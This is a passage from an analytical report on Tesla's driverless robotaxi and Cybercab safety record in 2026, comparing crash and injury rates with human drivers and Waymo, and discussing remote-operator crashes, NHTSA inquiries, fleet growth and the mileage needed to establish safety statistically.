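|---|---|---|---|
| 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, with monitors | One per 229,000 miles | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |
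| 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, with monitors | One per 500,000 miles | 8.8 | 4.8 to 14.7 |
| 24 crashes in 2 million driverless miles | One per 229,000 miles | 2.7 | 1.8 to 4.1 |
| 24 crashes in 2 million driverless miles | One per 500,000 miles | 6.0 | 3.8 to 8.9 |
| 24 crashes in 2 million driverless miles | Urban, 4.06 per million | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| About 4 of those 24 | Urban, 4.06 per million | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.3 |

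The last row is an illustration. The institute's researchers judged about one in six of Waymo's 372 crashes serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about four of its 24 driverless crashes would be that serious, and its rate would be half the human rate. If the share were one in three, Tesla's rate would be almost exactly the same as the human rate.

It could well be higher for Tesla than for Waymo. In June 2025 NHTSA added a minimum level of property damage for reporting minor crashes, so Tesla's file would not include the most trivial crashes, which Waymo had to report in earlier years. Until someone reads all 24 descriptions and applies the institute's test to each, the driverless record is compatible with Tesla being much safer than human drivers on police-reported crashes, and with its being somewhat worse.

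Comparing Tesla with Waymo avoids relying on what human drivers report. Waymo had 372 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million, compared with 12 per million for Tesla. Tesla's rate is about 60% higher, with an interval from barely higher to 2.4 times as high. Waymo's count excludes crashes on private property, whereas Tesla's includes parking lots, which makes Tesla look worse. The newer reporting threshold makes Tesla look better. These two differences are unlikely to cancel out, so a modest gap between the companies could disappear or widen.

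Tesla's injury record is the most encouraging part of its crash data. At the average human rate in Waymo's comparison, drivers would have had between seven and eight injury crashes in two million miles, and Motorhead's account mentions only one for the driverless cars. But at a rate closer to that of human drivers in Phoenix, the expected number is about four. At that rate, a fleet no better than human drivers would have one or none about 9% of the time, and two more injury crashes would remove most of Tesla's apparent advantage. Some of Tesla's cars, like some of Waymo's, are also empty and so have no occupants to injure.

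*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors in July that the company had driven its first 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". That claim depends on what Tesla counts as notable. The company had already told NHTSA about a car that hit a tree stump, another that hit the chain in Dallas, and a collision with an SUV after which a Tesla had to be towed. None of these was serious. But even by Tesla's definition, the rule of three gives only 95% confidence that notable incidents happened less than once every 127,000 miles.

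### What Tesla kept back

According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to withhold three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within its service area and conditions, and the description of what happened.

For about a year, Tesla withheld every crash description as confidential business information. It argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. The argument has some merit, since descriptions of failures do reveal which situations the software handles poorly. But Waymo, Zoox and the other operators faced the same competition and published their descriptions.

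In May 2026 Tesla stopped withholding its crash descriptions and released all 17 then on file. The secrecy had probably hurt its reputation. In February, Gioino had called a 17 mph collision with a fixed object "perhaps most damning". Tesla's description shows that uneven pavement had punctured a tyre, which touched a curb as the car slowed to pull over. Nobody outside the company could have known that, so critics reasonably assumed something worse.

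The descriptions are still Tesla's version of events, and they aren't always consistent. For a crash in Austin in June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but in another field of the same report it recorded its own car as backing up. If Tesla published the video, people could see which entry is right.

### Staff driving the cars remotely

Tesla's descriptions show that its staff sometimes drive the cars remotely and were already doing so in July 2025. Timothy Lee could not tell from that year's launch videos whether staff were driving remotely.

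| Where and when | What the remote operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| Houston, May 2026 | A tree stump hidden in grass | 2 mph |
| Dallas, August 2026 | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| Austin, August 2026 | A dumpster | 1 mph |

In at least four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The first of these crashes caused one of the two injuries on the monitored record.

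Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but companies don't file a crash report when a takeover goes well. Tesla could have had five bad takeovers out of ten or out of 50,000. It doesn't publish the total, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous remote takeovers are.

The five crashes show that Tesla's driverless cars sometimes depend on a human driver, which a low crash rate can hide. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but it told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

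Three of the five crashes happened after Tesla began removing monitors. Leaving those three out would lower the driverless crash rate from 12 to 10.5 per million miles. That would be reasonable in a study of the software, but a passenger or the owner of the parked SUV has good reason to count them.

### The Cybercab crashes

In early October 2026, a Reddit user posted photographs of a gold Cybercab stopped on South Broad Street in Philadelphia without the outer panel of its left door. The user had not seen the crash. On 7 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that nobody knew who was at fault, whether the software was driving or whether anyone was hurt.

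The crash is almost worthless as evidence about driverless safety. Tesla had no permit to run automated vehicles in Pennsylvania, so a human was probably driving or supervising. The impact may also have been milder than the pictures suggest. The Cybercab's panels are moulded plastic held on by fasteners, so a glancing blow could take one off, and the glass was intact and the door's frame did not look bent.

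Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that federal records listed eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved supervised cars with steering wheels and pedals, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. It isn't clear whether the Philadelphia crash in the records is the one in the photographs.

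In the collisions Loynds describes, one car hit a pothole at 5 mph, another was hit from behind by another driver, and a third crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3 mph. The third seems the most worrying because, even at walking pace, the car was where pedestrians expect to be safe. There was also a 53 mph crash with another car, for which Tesla listed the injuries as "unknown".

Accounts of the Cybercab injuries conflict. Loynds describes a crash in Austin at 5 mph that sent someone to hospital. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same eight crashes, places both injury crashes in faster test drives with a human aboard. If Webtekno is right, and if Motorhead counted one of those as driverless, the driverless cars may have had no injury crash by the end of September, because the numbers are so small that one misclassified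 report can change the conclusion.

### Why the figures for Tesla owners don't help

Tesla has far more data on FSD (Supervised) than on its robotaxis. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, cites nearly two billion miles driven with the system in 2025 and 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events than in manually driven Teslas. Gioino reports an older Tesla figure of one crash every 6.36 million miles with driver assistance on.

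That older figure can't be compared with the driverless rate of one crash every 83,000 miles, because the two cover different crashes on different roads. The 76-fold difference between them therefore doesn't show that a Tesla crashes 76 times as often without a human driver, and the older figure isn't evidence that the robotaxis are safe.

The main difficulty is that the owner catches some of the software's mistakes. An owner who brakes early also prevents an emergency braking event, so the count of those events partly depends on the owner's attention. The roads differ too. Motorhead, using Tesla's own reports, puts city driving at only 42% of the miles in October 2026, while the robotaxis work mainly in cities.

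The threshold for reporting crashes to NHTSA is also higher with driver assistance. At least 13 of the 17 early robotaxi crashes caused nothing worse than property damage, so they probably would not have had to be reported if an owner had been driving with driver assistance.

Some serious crashes may be missing as well. Senator Markey's office has argued that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla's automatic system. Tesla acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can affect the data it captures. Nobody has shown how many crashes this leaves out.

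Critics misuse these figures too. ArenaEV's *Inside Tesla's redacted record crash surge* counts 826 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the first half of 2026, up about 74% in a year. Active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) grew by 67% in the year to September, so heavier use could explain much of that rise. Motorhead finds a steeper increase in crashes that set off airbags, which may mean supervised driving is getting more dangerous. But the cause could be less attentive owners, which wouldn't affect robotaxis because they have no owners at the wheel.

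Electrek reported in July that Tesla was still redacting nearly all the details of these crashes after releasing the robotaxi descriptions. This makes the deaths hard to assess. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three in which Tesla or another party had reported that Autopilot or FSD was engaged, but such a report doesn't establish that the software caused the crash.

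### What regulators have asked

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains that the inquiry concerns how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as not applying. The agency sent Tesla 21 requests, with answers due by 30 October. The inquiry has little to do with the software, since a car could meet all of those standards and still drive badly.

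A petition that NHTSA was reviewing in October concerns the driving more directly. It alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The agency put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. Its review is not a finding, but the allegation is unusually easy to test because Tesla has the speed and position of every car. Data from a few thousand trips past schools would show whether the cars slow down, even if no child had been hurt.

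## Tesla's expansion as evidence of safety

Tesla's driverless taxis covered about 100,000 miles a week in August 2026 and about 1.6 million a week by early December. Most of that growth came after Understanding Robots assessed the expansion in October. How much the expansion shows about safety depends on what Tesla would have done if its cars were dangerous.

### How fast the service has grown

Tesla announces its total driverless mileage from time to time, and the gaps between announcements give the average pace.

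| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles so far | Average pace since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 100,000 a week |
| 30 September | About 2 million | 260,000 a week |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 430,000 a week |
| 2 December | 10 million | 1.1 million a week |

The October total comes from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, as summarised in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief. The latest pace comes from *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (2026), in which the Chinese blogger 常岩CY relays Tesla's own mileage counter. According to the counter, the fleet was driving 370,793 kilometres a day in early December, or about 1.6 million miles a week, up from 564,000 miles a week a month and a half earlier. The earlier figure is very close to the 558,000 miles that Lambert reported for Tesla's best week up to late October,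 which is a good reason to trust the blogger's numbers.

Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether the 10 million miles included supervised driving. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that Tesla described them all as driverless. The weekly mileage figures support this. If weekly mileage rose steadily from 564,000 to 1.6 million between 18 October and 2 December, the cars would have added about 7 million miles, for a total of 10.1 million, and few of the reported miles would have been supervised.

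The number of cities with the service has grown less sharply than the mileage. By 19 November Tesla was offering driverless rides in eight cities, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Since the summer it had added two, Fort Worth and San Antonio, both in Texas. The Bay Area cars still had drivers. The Cybercab was available only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December, and the other cities had the Model Y.

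Tesla's Austin service area grew by 56% to 689 square miles in early December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). It now includes the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Suburban roads usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so Tesla's crash rate could fall after the expansion even if its software did not improve.

Tesla has also lengthened its hours. The service closed at 10 pm on the Cybercab's launch weekend, and by late October it ran from 6 am to midnight. It is less clear whether the service has expanded to highways. A photograph in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) shows a Cybercab on Interstate 280 near Palo Alto on 19 September, but Tesla had no driverless service in California, so it can't have been an ordinary driverless taxi ride. In Austin that month, riders complained that the cars avoided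 highways.

### Registered cars and working cars

The Next Web's *Tesla's Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* noted over the summer that Tesla publishes no fleet numbers, so outsiders have to piece them together.

| Count | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercabs on the Texas register, late November | 1,107 | Cars that Tesla has built and registered |
| Cybercabs that riders had logged, late November | 518 | Cars that somebody has seen |
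| All Tesla robotaxis, early December | More than 1,300 | Cars found in public and crowd-sourced data |

The Cybercab figures come from *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Tesla registered 285 of the cars on a single day, 26 November, so many of the cars that nobody had logged may have been new. The fleet total comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a community website. The site also counts trips, but only those its users report, so it can't show how many cars had a paying passenger on a given day.

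Counts like these can be badly misleading. Around the start of June, Tesla was authorised to run 42 driverless cars in Texas. Electrek reported that people had seen only 31 Tesla robotaxis across all its markets during the previous week, 14 of them without a monitor.

By December, most of the fleet seemed to be in use. Dividing 1.6 million miles a week among 1,300 cars gives about 176 miles per car per day. Waymo's cars averaged about 160 in the spring, going by Lambert's mileage and the fleet of 3,500 reported in Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Tesla's mileage is therefore plausible for 1,300 busy taxis, but not if hundreds of them were parked. Some of the 1,300 may be Bay Area cars with drivers, in which case the driverless ones would have to be even busier. Some of the miles were presumably driven empty between passengers.

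The register also shows that Tesla must have built at least 1,107 Cybercabs. Musk has said he eventually wants two million of them in the United States. If Tesla registered 285 every day, reaching that number would take 19 years. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, he said Tesla would sell "a few" that month and many more in 2027.

### The week Tesla passed Waymo in Austin

In late October a chart of driverless miles in Austin circulated on X. It showed Tesla at 438,000 miles for the week ending 18 October and Waymo at 406,000. Musk replied that it "was never a real contest".

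Robotaxi Tracker drew the chart from the companies' reports. Tesla reports its mileage weekly, but Waymo publishes each quarter's mileage about three months after the quarter ends, so its October mileage in Austin was not yet public. The chart therefore compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for April to June. Tesla's mileage had risen 30% in that week, so a week earlier it would have been about 337,000 miles, well below Waymo's average.

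Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's 558,000. Nearly four fifths of Tesla's driverless miles that week were in Austin, so Musk had chosen the one city where the comparison favored Tesla.

The sevenfold gap is now out of date too. Tesla was driving 1.6 million miles a week in December, about two fifths of Waymo's spring figure. Waymo has also grown, from 3,500 cars in June to 4,488 in November. If each car still drove as far as in the spring, Waymo would drive about 5 million miles a week, roughly three times Tesla's figure. Waymo's suspension of freeway rides in November may have lowered its mileage.

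Neither company's mileage shows that its cars are safe, since a less safe car can drive just as far. But two fleets of similar size in one city allow a much better comparison, because they share weather, traffic and police. At 438,000 miles a week, Tesla would cover 5.7 million miles in Austin in a quarter. Human drivers would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance at the rate in Tesla's safety report. Waymo's figures for the last quarter of 2026 should come out around the end of March, and comparing injuries per mile then would be far more informative than the chart.

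### The hopeful case

*Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026), published the day before the Cybercab launch, gave reasons to expect Tesla to expand quickly. Paxton, who writes the robotics newsletter *It Can Think!*, pointed to 25 of Tesla's cars in Tampa, 17 in Bellevue near Seattle, sightings in New York, and one he had seen himself in Pittsburgh. Tesla was betting that software trained end to end on driving data would let it enter new cities faster than Waymo. Paxton saw some evidence for this, because Tesla's Autopilot already works in many countries and Wayve, which takes a similar approach, had driven through 90 cities in 90 days.

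Three months later, he seems to have been right about how fast Tesla would expand. Its weekly mileage has grown more than tenfold. But it still has no public service in Bellevue, New York or Pittsburgh, so parked cars and test cars have so far been a poor guide to where passengers would soon ride. His evidence on learning is about whether a car can handle unfamiliar streets at all, which is easier than driving millions of miles without a serious mistake. That evidence is also limited, because owners supervise Autopilot and one visit to each of 90 cities is a small sample.

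Paxton was writing more about expansion than safety. The argument that growth is evidence of safety also relies on Tesla knowing how its cars drive and paying when they crash. An injured Cybercab passenger has no driver to sue, so any claim would probably be against Tesla. If the company still removes the monitors and puts hundreds more cars on the road, it must think crashes will be rare or cheap enough to bear.

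Tesla's expansion is some evidence of safety. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) cited a volunteer tracker in which drivers using Tesla's supervised software had to make a critical intervention about every 340 miles. At that rate, Tesla's present fleet would need nearly 700 critical interventions a day, with nobody in the car to make them. Many missed interventions would not lead to a crash, but enough would that the service could hardly have lasted a week. Tesla must have greatly improved the software, or have remote staff who catch many of its mistakes, or both.

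How much Tesla's expansion should persuade a sceptic depends on how likely Tesla would have been to expand with less safe cars. Suppose that a company whose cars are safer than human drivers would expand like this 90% of the time, and one whose cars are more dangerous would do so 10% of the time. Someone who was 50% sure that the cars are safer should then become 90% sure. If the rewards for growing are so large that the company with dangerous cars would expand 60% of the time, the same person should become only 60% sure. Even that increase is larger than 100 uneventful miles as a passenger can justify.

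### What Tesla gains by growing

Musk has a large financial incentive to expand Tesla's robotaxi service. Shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion, and one of its targets is a million robotaxis in operation.

Live in the Future, a website that analysed Tesla's July earnings call, put Tesla's share price at 290 times earnings and the company's value at $3 million per unsupervised mile. That implies a total value of about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% change in the share price changes the total value of shareholders' stock by about $11 billion.

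Ordinary crash claims are small by comparison. If Tesla's cars injured people as often as human drivers do, 1.6 million miles a week would produce about 240 injury crashes a year. If each crash cost Tesla, say, $1 million, the total would be $240 million, or about 2% of what shareholders would gain from a 1% rise in the share price. Liability alone would therefore not stop Tesla from running cars that were as dangerous as human drivers.

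Tesla has more to fear from a crash that shuts the service down. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reported the regulator's questions about the Cybercab in September, and Tesla's shares fell about 1% that day, so investors react to that kind of threat. But when Tesla removed the monitors, its own data could not yet have ruled out a disaster that comes once in tens of millions of miles, so the company may have been sincerely confident without having enough miles to know whether the service was that safe.

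Musk's missed forecasts are a good reason to ignore the figure of two million Cybercabs, and Kothari advises scepticism about it. But they also count slightly in Tesla's favour on safety. Tesla let Musk's public deadline for removing the Austin monitors pass, and it kept the fleet tiny once it had removed them. The Next Web reported about 17 cars in Austin in the summer, down from about 25 in the spring. A company that cared only about appearances would have removed the monitors sooner and run more cars, unless it was short of remote staff or was waiting for the Cybercab.

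The decision also shows confidence in Tesla's remote staff as well as its software. Musk said at the December meeting that Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and that the software to let an owner do this was unfinished. Tesla may be satisfied that the cars and the staff together are safe, which is what matters to a passenger today. The decision is less reassuring about a fleet of a million cars, because Tesla would have to hire far more staff or make cars that need their help far less often.

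Other companies have expanded confidently and been wrong. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* notes that regulators fully approved Cruise's San Francisco service in August 2023, and Cruise stopped operating before the end of that year. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways and then had to stop. But Waymo has had a very good injury record during its larger expansion on city streets. Since expansion came before both the failures and the successes, we can't predict from Tesla's expansion alone whether it will succeed or fail.

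### Is the Cybercab legal?

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. NHTSA can check the claim afterwards. Tesla certified the Cybercab this way, and NHTSA opened its inquiry on launch day.

The dispute concerns rules written for cars with drivers. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla argues the rules on manual controls do not cover a car that has none. The NHTSA notice describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", which leaves open whether someone could attach controls temporarily. That may be why the agency asked whether a human can operate a Cybercab. If a human can, Tesla would have a harder time arguing that rules for drivers don't apply.

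Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public version of the answers contained no information.

Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. Federal law lets NHTSA exempt a car from particular standards, for example when the maker shows that it is at least as safe overall as a car that complies. But such an exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla registered more than a tenth of that number on 26 November alone, and reaching two million Cybercabs under that limit would take 800 years. Given Musk's ambitions, Tesla had an obvious reason to argue that it needed no exemption.

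The government may settle the question by changing the rules. In July, CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* (2026) reported that federal officials might allow robotaxis without steering wheels. A new rule would help the cars Tesla builds afterward, but it might not settle whether Tesla certified the earlier ones correctly. If NHTSA decides against Tesla, the company could have to take Cybercabs off the road, because a software update can't fix a missing brake pedal.

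Tesla kept registering cars while their legality was unresolved. It may simply expect to win. But a company willing to build more than a thousand cars before knowing whether they are legal may also be willing to expand before its crash data are conclusive, so its expansion is weaker evidence that the cars are safe.

State law also affects where Tesla expands. Its driverless service operates only in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than most states. California requires permits that Tesla did not have, so its absence from Los Angeles is no evidence that its software would fail there. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to obtain authorisation for driverless cars. Tesla initially had 42 authorisations, compared with 577 for Waymo and 317 for Avride, another robotaxi company. Tesla itself certified its Model Y robotaxis as Level 4, so their presence in Dallas doesn't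 mean that a regulator has tested how they drive.

Even if NHTSA finds that the Cybercab breaks a rule about mirrors, the car might still hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The equipment standards mainly affect what happens to people once a crash begins, not how often the software causes one.

### How many more miles Tesla needs

In July, Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of matching Tesla's claimed 380,000 miles without a notable incident, and that Tesla needed nearly three times that distance for a meaningful result. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* reported that Tesla had covered most of the needed distance by 3 September. Tesla now drives that far in less than a week.

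How many more miles Tesla needs to drive depends on the kind of crash and on how safe its cars are. The table gives the mileage at which Tesla would have at least an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its cars have fewer crashes than human drivers. The times assume that Tesla keeps driving 1.6 million miles a week, or 84 million a year, on top of the first 10 million.

| Tesla's true crash rate | Any injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
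|---|---|---|---|
| 80% below human drivers | 2 million miles (already driven) | 28 million (under 3 months) | 290 million (3 years) |
| 50% below | 7 million (already driven) | 87 million (11 months) | 880 million (10 years) |
| 20% below | 49 million (6 months) | 640 million (7½ years) | 6.4 billion (76 years) |

The human rates behind the table are these:

- Tesla's safety report expects nine injury crashes from human drivers in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million.
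- Waymo expects about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, or one per 4.5 million.
- The insurance institute's figures for large urban areas give one fatal crash per 45 million miles.

In the top right-hand entry, human drivers would have about 6.3 fatal crashes over 290 million miles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have a 5% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes would average 1.3 and have an 87% chance of two or fewer. Two or fewer would therefore be good evidence that the cars were better than human drivers.

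Tesla's driverless cars have already driven far enough to show a large advantage over human drivers on injuries. Waymo needed only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta to show a clear reduction in injury crashes, and Tesla passed that distance in November. Tesla's claim in its October report of no injuries in the first 3.1 million miles is the strongest evidence so far that its cars hurt people less often than human drivers do. If human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance, a fleet no safer than them would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none.

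Tesla's result depends on its own crash count and on which human drivers it chose for comparison. The federal files may include an injury crash with no monitor aboard. If that crash is counted, and the human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles (the insurance institute's figure for greater San Francisco), a fleet no safer than human drivers would have one injury crash or none over the same distance about 10% of the time, so Tesla's result would be encouraging but inconclusive.

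Tesla's additional miles can show how safe its cars are only once the crash reports for those miles are public. The federal counts stop at the end of September, so they cover about a fifth of Tesla's 10 million miles. Between 18 October and 2 December, Tesla's cars drove 6.9 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about four. The reports for that period will show which figure Tesla is closer to, provided that it has reported every crash.

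Showing that Tesla's cars are safe enough on deaths will take much longer. Tesla would need 136 million miles without a fatal crash, about 18 months at the current pace, just to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers. One death in that time would lengthen the wait, even if another driver caused it. Faster growth would shorten these times, as long as Tesla doesn't make the software worse in the meantime. If Tesla drove as far each week as Waymo did in the spring, the three years in the table would shrink to about 16 months, and the 76 years to about 32 years.
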